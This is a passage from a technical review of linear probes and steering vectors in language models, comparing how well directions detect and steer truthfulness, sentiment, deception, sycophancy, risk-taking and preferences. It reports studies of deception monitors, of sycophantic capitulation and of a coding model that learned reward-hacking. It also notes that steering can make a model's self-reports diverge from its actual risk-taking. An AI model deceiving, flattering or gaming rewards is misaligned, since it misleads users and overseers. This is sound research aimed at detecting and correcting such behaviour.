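| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the strongest steering directions lay between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

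Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using a coarser set of six directions. They treated every direction within one standard error of the best as equally good. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of good steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the range of good probes did, and in 55 the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference pushed answers slightly the wrong way. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests would.

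Much of the pattern follows from geometry. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the behaviour. At a fixed side effect, a direction's relative effect is then

$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}} \cos(\theta_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

where $S$ is the steering effect and $a$ is the strength that produces the chosen side effect. Directions near the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and they could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before reaching the same side effect. With a cosine of 0.25 and 1.5 times the strength, the effect would be 38% of the mean difference's. This simple formula predicted the shape of all six measured curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

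### The sentiment exception

The formula underestimated the effect for sentiment. At $100\tau$ in Qwen, it predicted 1.19 times the mean difference's effect, but the measured ratio was 1.51. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose a direction on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, it beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%.

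Most of this advantage seems to come from a mismatch between the texts used to fit the directions and the prompts that were steered. The sentiment directions were fitted to the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steered prompts had 24 words and the closing phrase. When the researchers fitted the directions to the steering prompts as a control, the effect at $\tau$ fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's (last column of the table). The advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

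The same control, which removed an instruction from the steering prompt, gave an odd result for truthfulness in Gemma. The direction at $\tau$ now beat the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

The evidence that good probes and good steering directions differ is fairly solid, but the evidence for the exact location of the best steering direction isn't. The best direction also changed when the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it. In the four cases where rotation produced a large enough side effect to compare, steering still worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness in Llama, however, an in-between direction beat the mean difference by 73%. That figure is hard to interpret because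 their method rotated activations more on the task than on the neutral text used to measure side effects.

The steering in these experiments was weak. For truthfulness, steering with the mean difference multiplied the odds of the true answer against the best false one by about 1.4 to 1.8, which often isn't enough to change the model's answer. The results held over a fourfold range of strengths, but stronger steering could have different effects.

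The separation was also weaker for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. In the experiment where steering made models say "I don't know" more often, steering with the best probe had 73% to 100% of the effect on uncertain errors that steering with the mean difference had. A random direction with the same side effect raised abstentions on these errors by 1 to 9 percentage points, much less than the mean difference did.

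The mean difference, fitted to texts like those the model will process during steering, is a sensible first choice. The direction at $100\tau$ is a good second candidate, since it did at least as well as the mean difference in all six of the main comparisons and takes little extra work to compute.

### Three behaviours in one model

Truthfulness and sentiment are properties of statements and reviews. Bajwa and Poesio made a similar comparison for deception, high stakes and sycophancy, all in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted five probes for each behaviour and tested them on unfamiliar data:

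| Probe | Deception AUROC | High-stakes AUROC | Sycophancy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | **0.879** |
| Mean difference, mean pooling | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean pooling | **0.722** | **0.774** | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

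The deception column combines two different tests. The first has 54 examples built like the training data, where the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on it. The second has 742 roleplay examples where the answer itself contains the lie, and no probe scored above 0.71 on it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on the roleplay examples with Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the gap is due to their own model's smaller size. They give the same explanation for high stakes, where McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe scored about 0.96 on the same conversations, compared with Bajwa and Poesio's 0.755. Size probably doesn't explain the whole high-stakes gap, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on the 70B one, a much smaller difference.

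For steering, Bajwa and Poesio used the two mean-pooled directions and the one from the attention probe. These are the normalised indirect effects (NIE) on unfamiliar data at a strength of 2, where 1 is the full difference between the two kinds of transcript:

| Direction | Deception (roleplay) | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | **0.35** | **1.34** | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.04 | 0.32 | near 0 |
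| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.21 | 0.68 | **0.77** |

As in the earlier work, logistic regression with mean pooling was best for detecting deception and high stakes, and the mean difference was best for steering. On the smaller deception test, the logistic direction shifted behaviour the wrong way, with an NIE of −0.09 at a strength of 2 and 0.09 at −2. The mean difference had little effect on that test, with an NIE of 0.05.

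However, this comparison favours the mean difference, which moves the activation further than the other vectors at the same strength. Steering with the mean difference at a strength of 2 also lowered the average coherence score on the high-stakes conversations from 6.2 to 3.9, while the other two directions left it at about 6. Some of the mean difference's larger effect may therefore come from disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at equal side effects avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence that the direction itself matters.

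### Why sycophancy came out differently

For sycophancy, the mean difference fitted to the last token was the best detector, and the direction from the attention probe had the largest NIE. Bajwa and Poesio think the training texts explain much of this reversal. Their sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word, so mean pooling dilutes the signal from that word.

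In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim. Its steering vector may therefore have done better because of the token positions it was fitted on, rather than because logistic regression suits sycophancy.

The obvious test is to steer with the last-token mean difference, which was the best sycophancy detector. Bajwa and Poesio left it out because steering changes every token, while this direction is computed from only one. Without that test, we cannot tell whether sycophancy reverses the usual pattern or mean pooling produced a poor mean difference.

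### When the two measures disagree

The reversal also depends on the choice of measure. In Bajwa and Poesio's arithmetic test, NIE and the judge's 1-to-10 scores for the steered model's own replies gave almost opposite answers:

| Steering | NIE | Judged sycophancy | Judged coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Mean difference, strength 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Mean difference, strength 1 | −0.92 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
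| Mean difference, strength 2 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Learned attention, strength 1 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 8.4 |

Steering with the attention probe's direction made the model more likely to call a candid transcript sycophantic, but the model's own replies stayed candid. Steering with the mean difference at a strength of 1 made the model's replies highly sycophantic, but made it less likely to call the transcripts sycophantic. At a strength of 2, the replies were nonsense.

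When the directions are judged by what the model wrote, only the mean difference produced much sycophancy, so the reversal disappears. That result is also fragile, because it appears at only one steering strength, where the replies were already losing coherence. However, the same spike occurred on the familiar data, with a score of 9.7.

The measures also disagreed on the other behaviours. In the unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the mean difference had an NIE of 1.34 at a strength of 2, but the judged score rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. On familiar high-stakes prompts, the score rose from 4.1 to 7.5. In the deception roleplays, steering *away* from deception at a strength of −2 produced the highest judged score, 8.0, compared with 6.7 without steering, and coherence fell to 3.0.

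Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the right measure depends on the purpose. NIE matters if the steered model will judge text. Anyone who wants to change what a model writes has to measure its writing. Relying on NIE for that purpose would have led them to choose the wrong sycophancy vector.

### Choosing the layer

Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high stakes and sycophancy worked best about ten layers after the steered block, but their deception probe worked best at layer 12, inside the block steered for deception. They suggest that detection peaks later for more complex behaviours. Detecting sycophancy, for example, requires combining what the reply says with whether the user's claim is true.

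They chose all these layers using the mean difference, which may have put the logistic directions at a disadvantage.

Sadeghi and Becker's results for Llama-3.1-8B show how far apart detection and steering can be. The steering effects below are those of the mean difference, in units of log-probability for truthfulness and log-odds for sentiment:

| Layer of 32 | Truthfulness AUROC | Truthfulness steering effect | Sentiment AUROC | Sentiment steering effect |
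|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

A truthfulness probe at layer 28 is nearly as accurate as one at layer 10, but steering at layer 28 has almost no effect. Truthfulness steering also weakened in the later layers of Qwen and Gemma. Sentiment steering stayed strong in late layers, perhaps because the test measures only the next word, and steering late can directly raise the probability of a word such as "great". Each layer had its own limit on side effects, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fall in steering effect from 0.46 to 0.01.

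A good way to choose the steering layer is to try steering at several layers, starting before the middle of the model. A probe's accuracy is not much help with this choice.

### Steering attention heads

Researchers can also steer only part of a layer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They fitted logistic probes to the residual stream, to the feed-forward steps and to individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention step.

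In Gemma-3-4B, the residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best feed-forward probe 97.3%. Among the heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave accurate probes. But steering those heads worked best:

| Steering | Correct answers abandoned, Gemma-3-4B | Correct answers abandoned, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful, no steering | 40.7% | 37.5% |
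| Attention heads | **34.4%** | **25.0%** |
| Feed-forward step | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, feed-forward step | 42.6% | 44.7% |

In Llama, steering the residual stream lowered the rate by about as much as steering along random directions did. In Gemma, residual-stream steering didn't lower the rate, although accuracy after the user's challenge rose from 42.6% to 46.9%. Steering the heads raised accuracy to 53.6%.

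The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The published percentages imply a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean that Llama abandoned 44 of 85 correct answers without steering and 21 of 84 with it, while Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 without steering and 31 of 90 with it. Gemma's drop of four answers could easily be chance. On two other sets of questions, steering the heads lowered the rates by 1 to 8 percentage points, and in Llama the instruction to stay truthful worked about as well on one of them.

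Genadi and colleagues found that the heads with the most accurate probes attend mainly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology. Steering these heads may therefore act at the point where the user's doubt starts to affect the answer. The directions also differ from those for truthfulness. Steering Gemma's heads in a truthful direction made its answers more accurate, but the model abandoned correct ones just as often.

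Sycophancy can still be steered through the residual stream. Whatever an attention head computes reaches the later layers through that stream, so some change to the stream must have the same effect as changing the head's output. Genadi and colleagues used only logistic directions, which tend to detect well and steer badly. Panickssery and colleagues had already changed sycophancy in Llama 2 by adding mean differences to the residual stream, though they measured a different kind of sycophancy. Steering with a mean difference at the same layers of Gemma and Llama would show whether the problem was the location or the direction.

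### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Successful steering shows that adding a direction is enough to change a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction, because a large enough push along a merely related direction can also change the behaviour. Ablation tests for this reliance by removing the direction's component from the activations, usually at every token, and checking whether the behaviour becomes less common.

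Suppose an activation's first entry causes deception and its second reflects formality, which has no effect on deception. If the deceptive training texts also happen to be more formal than the honest ones, the mean difference might be (1, 3). Adding this vector to an activation steers the model towards deception because it raises the first entry by 1. But most of the vector's length comes from formality, so ablating its direction removes little of the cause. In a new text that is deceptive but not unusually formal, the activation differs from an honest one by (1, 0). Ablation changes this difference to (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of the cause in place.

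The direction in this example detects deception in the training texts and steers the model, but ablating it would barely reduce deception in new texts. Matching the training pairs on formality would fix this problem.

Ablation can also mislead. If the behaviour doesn't change, later layers may have rebuilt the missing information, or the model may represent it along several directions. If the behaviour becomes less common, the ablation may have damaged the model more generally, so the test needs to ablate a random direction for comparison and check unrelated abilities. The test also has to use texts or prompts that produce the behaviour without ablation, since otherwise it can't show a reduction.

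*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a failed ablation test. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. They called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe scores also moved towards "true". Without the ablation test, this would look like good evidence that the persona changes the models' answers by changing what they represent as true.

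When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If the persona raised the share of false beliefs called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at 57%. A truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, yet the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Most of the effect must therefore reach the answer by a route that a single linear direction for truth doesn't capture. Ghosh is confident about the persona's effect, though less certain about the mechanism.

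A monitor can be useful even if it reads a direction that the model doesn't use, as long as its scores keep tracking the behaviour. They may stop tracking it in a new situation, because nothing forces the model's answers and the probe's scores to change together.

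## Does steering change what the model does?

Many steering tests only compare the probabilities of two answer tokens with and without steering. This takes one forward pass and no judge, but the model never generates a response. A vector can pass such a test and still have little effect on what the model writes or chooses. It can also shift answers in the intended direction on average while shifting many individual answers the opposite way.

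### Effects that vary from question to question

Braun measured this variation in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set tests one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun computed a mean-difference vector from 250 questions and added it at a strength of 1 while the model answered 500 others. The score for a question is

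$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^-$ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw number that the model converts into a token's probability. The steering effect is the change in $m$. If $m$ falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and only these two answers are possible, the probability of the target answer falls from 73% to 60%. Braun calls such a question anti-steerable.

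About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, and the share for a single behaviour ranged from 3% to 50%. The mean effect can still be positive when many questions are anti-steerable. For example, if steering raises $m$ by 3 on two-thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean effect is 1.67. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half the questions were anti-steerable, which is what a vector with no consistent effect would produce.

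Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer badly. One is how well the pairs agree. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two activations of pair $i$, and $v$ the average of these differences. Braun computed the cosine similarity between each $\delta_i$ and $v$, and behaviours with higher similarities had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. The length of the steering vector contains nearly the same information, because

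$$\lVert v\rVert = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert\delta_i\rVert\cos(\delta_i, v)$$

If the differences are all four times as long as $v$, their mean cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.25. The two texts in a pair then differ mostly in directions other than that of $v$.

The other predictor is $d'$, the separation of the two classes along the mean difference. Logistic and Fisher directions separated the classes almost perfectly even for the least steerable behaviours. This result is weak evidence because Braun scored the directions on the same activations used to fit them.

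Low agreement between pairs is a useful sign of unreliable steering only when the training texts have the same format. Braun also tried adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts. In some of these formats, the pairs agreed so well that ten were enough for a stable vector, whereas the standard format needed about 150. Yet steering was no more reliable, with 29% to 43% of questions anti-steerable depending on the format. This is probably because every pair contained the same two contrasting instructions, which made the differences within pairs similar even if they did not consistently reflect the behaviour.

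### Multiple choice and open text

A small change to a model's activations can settle a choice between two tokens, but in open text it has to change which of many possible replies the model writes. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) found that the effect of steering differed greatly between these two settings. They had Llama 3.3 70B describe 406 fictional characters and score them on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. They then used linear regression to find a direction for each trait at each layer.

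These directions worked well as probes, and steering with them reliably changed the model's answers to forced-choice questions. Steering had limited influence on open-ended text and when the prompt contained additional context. Regression directions are often better for detection than for steering, so the choice of direction may partly explain the limited influence.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

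Questionnaires are another shortcut, because asking a model whether it likes risks is easier than building a situation in which it can take them. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering changes both a model's self-reports and its behaviour. They applied the same vectors at the same strengths while four open models filled in questionnaires and, in separate conversations, performed risk-taking tasks. They compared every effect with the effects of random directions.

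Directions built from descriptions of personality beat the random directions in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of behaviour. Directions built from the model's own choices in the tasks did the reverse. They changed behaviour in all 16 tests, with a median effect 42 times the standard deviation of the random effects, while self-report stayed within the random range. (The 42 shows that the effect wasn't noise, not how many more risks the models took.)

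Only directions built from task instructions changed both, and they did so weakly. Much of their effect on behaviour came from wording. After the researchers removed twelve directions for superficial cues, mostly words about quantity, 32% of that effect remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices.

Adding together a direction that changes behaviour and one that changes self-report shifted behaviour and self-report the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction made the models report and take opposite levels of risk in 77% of cases, up from 8.5%. Someone could therefore steer a model to describe itself as cautious while taking more risks. These results cover only risk-taking, but they are a good reason not to treat a model's questionnaire answers as evidence that steering changed its behaviour.

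Steering can change a model's free behaviour in ways that are easy to check. The edit that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping, which Wang and colleagues identified as steering, also helped it solve more maths problems. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) steered a coding model whose training had made it cheat more often, and this suppressed the cheating while keeping successful honest solutions. Qu's method steers through a learned summary of how activations change over time, so its success doesn't show that a single mean-difference vector would be enough.

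### Comparing steering with a prompt

Prompting can also change what a model does, so steering needs to be compared with it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on Google's Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The benchmark asks for ordinary replies that incorporate a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and has 500 concepts for each of four model layers. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, its fluency and its relevance to the request.

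The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes any weak one. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5$, and a single 0 gives 0. The researchers chose each vector's strength on five requests and tested it on five others. They also tested how well most of the methods detect the concepts:

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | **0.894** |
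| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | **0.942** | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
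| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, prompting means instructing a language model to judge the text. The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but steered less than half as well. Prompting's lead was much larger in the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07 and the mean difference scored at most 0.32. For every steering method, increasing the steering strength made responses less relevant to the request.

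The training data put the mean difference at a disadvantage. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept, and Gemma wrote the examples without it, in response to different requests. The mean difference therefore reflected the author and topic as well as the concept.

AxBench's tasks also suit prompting, since it is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark because its concepts are often very specific and its requests weren't designed to test them. AxBench provides strong evidence about adding topics to text, but much weaker evidence about tendencies such as sycophancy or deception.

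### How far newer methods have closed the gap

*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to generate a new steering vector for each request. At layer 20, it scored slightly higher than prompting on AxBench, with 0.742 against 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.091 against 1.075 on the 9B model.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, narrowed the gap by studying what a prompt does to activations. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their method therefore learns how hard to push each token:

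$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ form a small probe that sets the steering strength for each token. All three are trained to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt causes, either at one layer or at every layer. The training examples come from prompting, so the method needs a prompt that works at least some of the time.

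They tested steering towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and adjusted the strength until replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The average trait scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Strength learned per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors with constant strength, every layer | **95.8** | 91.3 | 83.6 |
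| Strength learned per token, every layer | 92.5 | **96.4** | **83.9** |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Learning a strength for each token helped a lot at a single layer but little with trained vectors at every layer, so most of the improvement over the mean difference must come from training and from steering more layers. On AxBench, the every-layer version scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. Its replies were noticeably less relevant on the 2B model.

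Prompting still did well on formatting instructions, such as writing a given number of sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. The same vector can't specify two sections for one request and three for another. Combining a prompt with single-layer steering did better than the prompt alone in all four models tested, reaching 83% to 93%, though coherence fell by up to 6 points.

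Better mean differences have helped too. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tried to remove confounds such as topic. They compute how far a concept's average activation $\mu_t$ lies from the average over all concepts, $\mu_G$. They then find directions along which texts with the target concept vary more than texts with other concepts do, and keep only the part of the difference that lies in those directions:

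$$v_t = P_t(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

where $P_t$ projects onto the chosen directions. This requires examples of several concepts, but no training.

In one test, they made about 90% of the training examples come from one group of topics. The unprojected difference then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score 0.543. Here are their main results for Gemma-2-9B:

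| Method | Truthfulness (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Big Five (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Short prompt | 71.9 | **1.03** | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Projected difference | **92.2** | 0.84 | **82.4** | **89.4** |

Even the plain mean difference beat the prompt on three of the four tests. However, the comparison gave steering an advantage, because the researchers tuned the steering settings for each concept but used a short, fixed instruction as the prompt. Which method scores higher also depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, the prompt scored higher on the Big Five (85.8) than the plain mean difference (77.2).

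Prompting is no longer clearly better than steering in general, but it is still the baseline to beat. It takes minutes to try, while the steering methods that rival it need training or carefully prepared data. Most users need to know how a steering method compares with prompting, so a paper on steering should include that comparison.

### The sycophancy direction that disappeared

Sometimes there is no usable direction to steer with. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, pushed back on their answers, and let them answer again. The pushback took four forms, including simple doubt and a claim to be an expert. When their first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one more than 40% of the time.

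The researchers looked for a direction that predicts switching, using activations at the last token before the second answer. An early trial on Qwen, with 26 switches and 26 kept answers from 13 questions, gave an AUROC of 0.81. But every example in that test had also helped determine the direction. When they held out whole questions, AUROC fell to 0.53. The full results were:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
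|---|---|---|
| Correct answers switched to wrong ones | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| AUROC on the training examples | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| AUROC on held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Minimum set in advance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUROC for a control direction | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's score is barely above the threshold, and it is the best of 28 layers, so even that small margin may be luck. Other researchers can use the same steps to check a direction before steering with it:

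1. Define the behaviour by what the model finally does. Searching the reply for the correct answer missed many switches, because "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars". It underestimated switching by 18 to 24 percentage points compared with a language model that judged the final answer.
2. Separate different outcomes. Llama withdrew its answer without giving another in 8.2% of cases and Qwen in 1.4%, and the researchers counted these apart from switches.
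3. Match examples within each question. For every question that produced both outcomes, subtract the average activation for kept answers from the average for switches. Then average these differences over questions, so that the direction doesn't reflect which questions are hard.
4. Hold out whole questions when testing, since conversations about the same question are nearly identical.
5. Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the entire procedure, 20 times in this study. The threshold is the mean AUROC plus two standard deviations. For Qwen, it was $0.504 + 2 \times 0.035 = 0.574$.
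6. Run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists. Aamir and Bin Adil used prompts with and without pushback.
7. Set the minimum score before looking at the results.
8. If the direction passes, steer or ablate on questions that played no part in finding it. Theirs failed, so they did neither.

Pushback makes the prompt longer, so the control direction is very easy to find. Finding it shows that the software works, but not that the procedure would detect a subtle tendency. Requiring an AUROC of at least 0.70 could also exclude a useful steering vector, because the method scores a mean difference, which can steer well even when it detects the tendency poorly. Adding a regularised logistic probe would give a fairer test of what the activations contain.

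A sycophancy direction may still exist in larger models, at other tokens or in attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues had some success. But this result means that a high AUROC on a few dozen training examples is almost worthless as evidence.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt trained a vector that steers the model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two vectors that steer it towards an unrelated task when added together. These results challenge the linear representation hypothesis.

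Nothing in a transformer prevents a vector's effect from changing with its strength. For example, a feed-forward step can compute

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \text{ReLU}(\alpha - 3)$$

which is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards. With several such responses centred on different strengths, a single vector could trigger several behaviours.

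These results show that not every direction keeps the same meaning at all strengths, though some may still behave linearly over a useful range. Hewitt accepts that linear probes and additive steering work well, but objects to relying on linearity, especially for safety, when a model may process an intervention in some complicated way.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives further evidence against a simple reading of steering vectors. Shukla broke down vectors for 950 concepts into the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, and the matching concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. But sparse autoencoders were poor at both detecting and steering concepts in AxBench, so the mismatch may come from their directions or labels rather than from the steering vectors.

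Directions computed from ordinary examples often do behave linearly, which is the best reply to Hewitt. Kocielnik and colleagues' pairs of directions had their combined effect in 91% of cases, and Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons held over a fourfold range of strengths. Linearity is therefore a good first guess for directions computed as mean differences, though there are exceptions even among these ordinary directions. In Bajwa and Poesio's arithmetic test, steering produced highly sycophantic replies at a strength of 1 but not at 0.5 or 2.

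### Signs that steering has failed

Researchers can easily miss damage to the model if they measure only the target behaviour. The Alignment Forum post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring how much steering lowers the probability the model assigns to high-quality text. The table lists checks for the other problems.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to check |
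|---|---|---|
| Replies lose coherence as the behaviour increases | The push is too strong, or the judge counts nonsense as the behaviour | Lower the strength, and compare methods at equal coherence |
| The effect is no larger than a random direction's | Any disturbance of that size would do the same | Test many random directions with the same side effect |
| A readout or questionnaire changes but behaviour doesn't | The vector changes judgements or self-description | Give the model a task in which it can show the behaviour |
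| Forced choices change but open text doesn't | The push only tips close decisions between tokens | Score full replies, with and without extra context |
| The average improves but many inputs get worse | The behaviour has no consistent direction | Report the share that moves the wrong way, and check whether the pairs agree |
| The effect appears at only one strength | The model's response isn't linear | Test strengths above and below it on new prompts |
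| The direction works only on its training examples | Overfitting | Hold out whole questions and shuffle the labels |
| A short prompt works as well | Steering adds little in this case | Test the prompt alone, steering alone and both together |

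## Repeating the method on other models and architectures

A direction found in one model's activations has no meaning in another's, so the simplest way to study a second model is to reuse the labelled texts, collect new activations, and find a new direction and new settings. Repeating a probe this way usually works. Steering is less predictable, because the same procedure can control one model's choices almost completely and barely affect another's. There is much less evidence for newer architectures than for ordinary transformers.

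### Model size

McKenzie and colleagues repeated their high-stakes probe experiment on two smaller models. They kept the same training texts and learned-attention probe design, and chose a new layer for each model by testing every fifth layer. The mean AUROC on unfamiliar data was 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.916 for the original model, Llama-3.3-70B.

Comparing the two Llama models is a better test of the effect of size than comparing either with Gemma, which comes from another company and had different training data. The larger Llama model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its AUROC is only 0.029 higher. A Llama model with 27 billion parameters might score higher or lower than Gemma, so we can't conclude from Gemma's score that most of this gain occurs by that size.

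Increasing model size improved the probe less than it improved the model's own answers when researchers asked it whether a conversation was high-stakes. The score for those answers rose from 0.877 at 8B to 0.929 at 70B. The probe scored slightly higher than the model's answers at 8B and slightly lower at 70B.

For deception, model size may matter more. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on a 70B model did far better than Bajwa and Poesio's probes on an 8B model on the same roleplays, but the two teams trained their probes differently. The search for a sycophancy direction in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters might also have failed because the models were so small, but nobody has reported the same search on a larger model.

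### Task preferences in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested one recipe for both probing and steering on two model families. They wanted to find out whether a model represents how much it favours a task. They showed the model two tasks, let it choose which one to complete, and repeated this for many pairs from a pool of 6,000. They then gave each task a utility $\mu$ that best explained the choices. In the version of the model that the project used,

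$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. If two tasks have utilities of 1.0 and 0.2, the model should choose the first 79% of the time.

The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the penalty and 1,000 for testing. The steering swing in the table is the difference between how often the model chose a task when steering favoured it and when steering opposed it.

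| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation on topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Steering swing | 0.94 | 0.06 |

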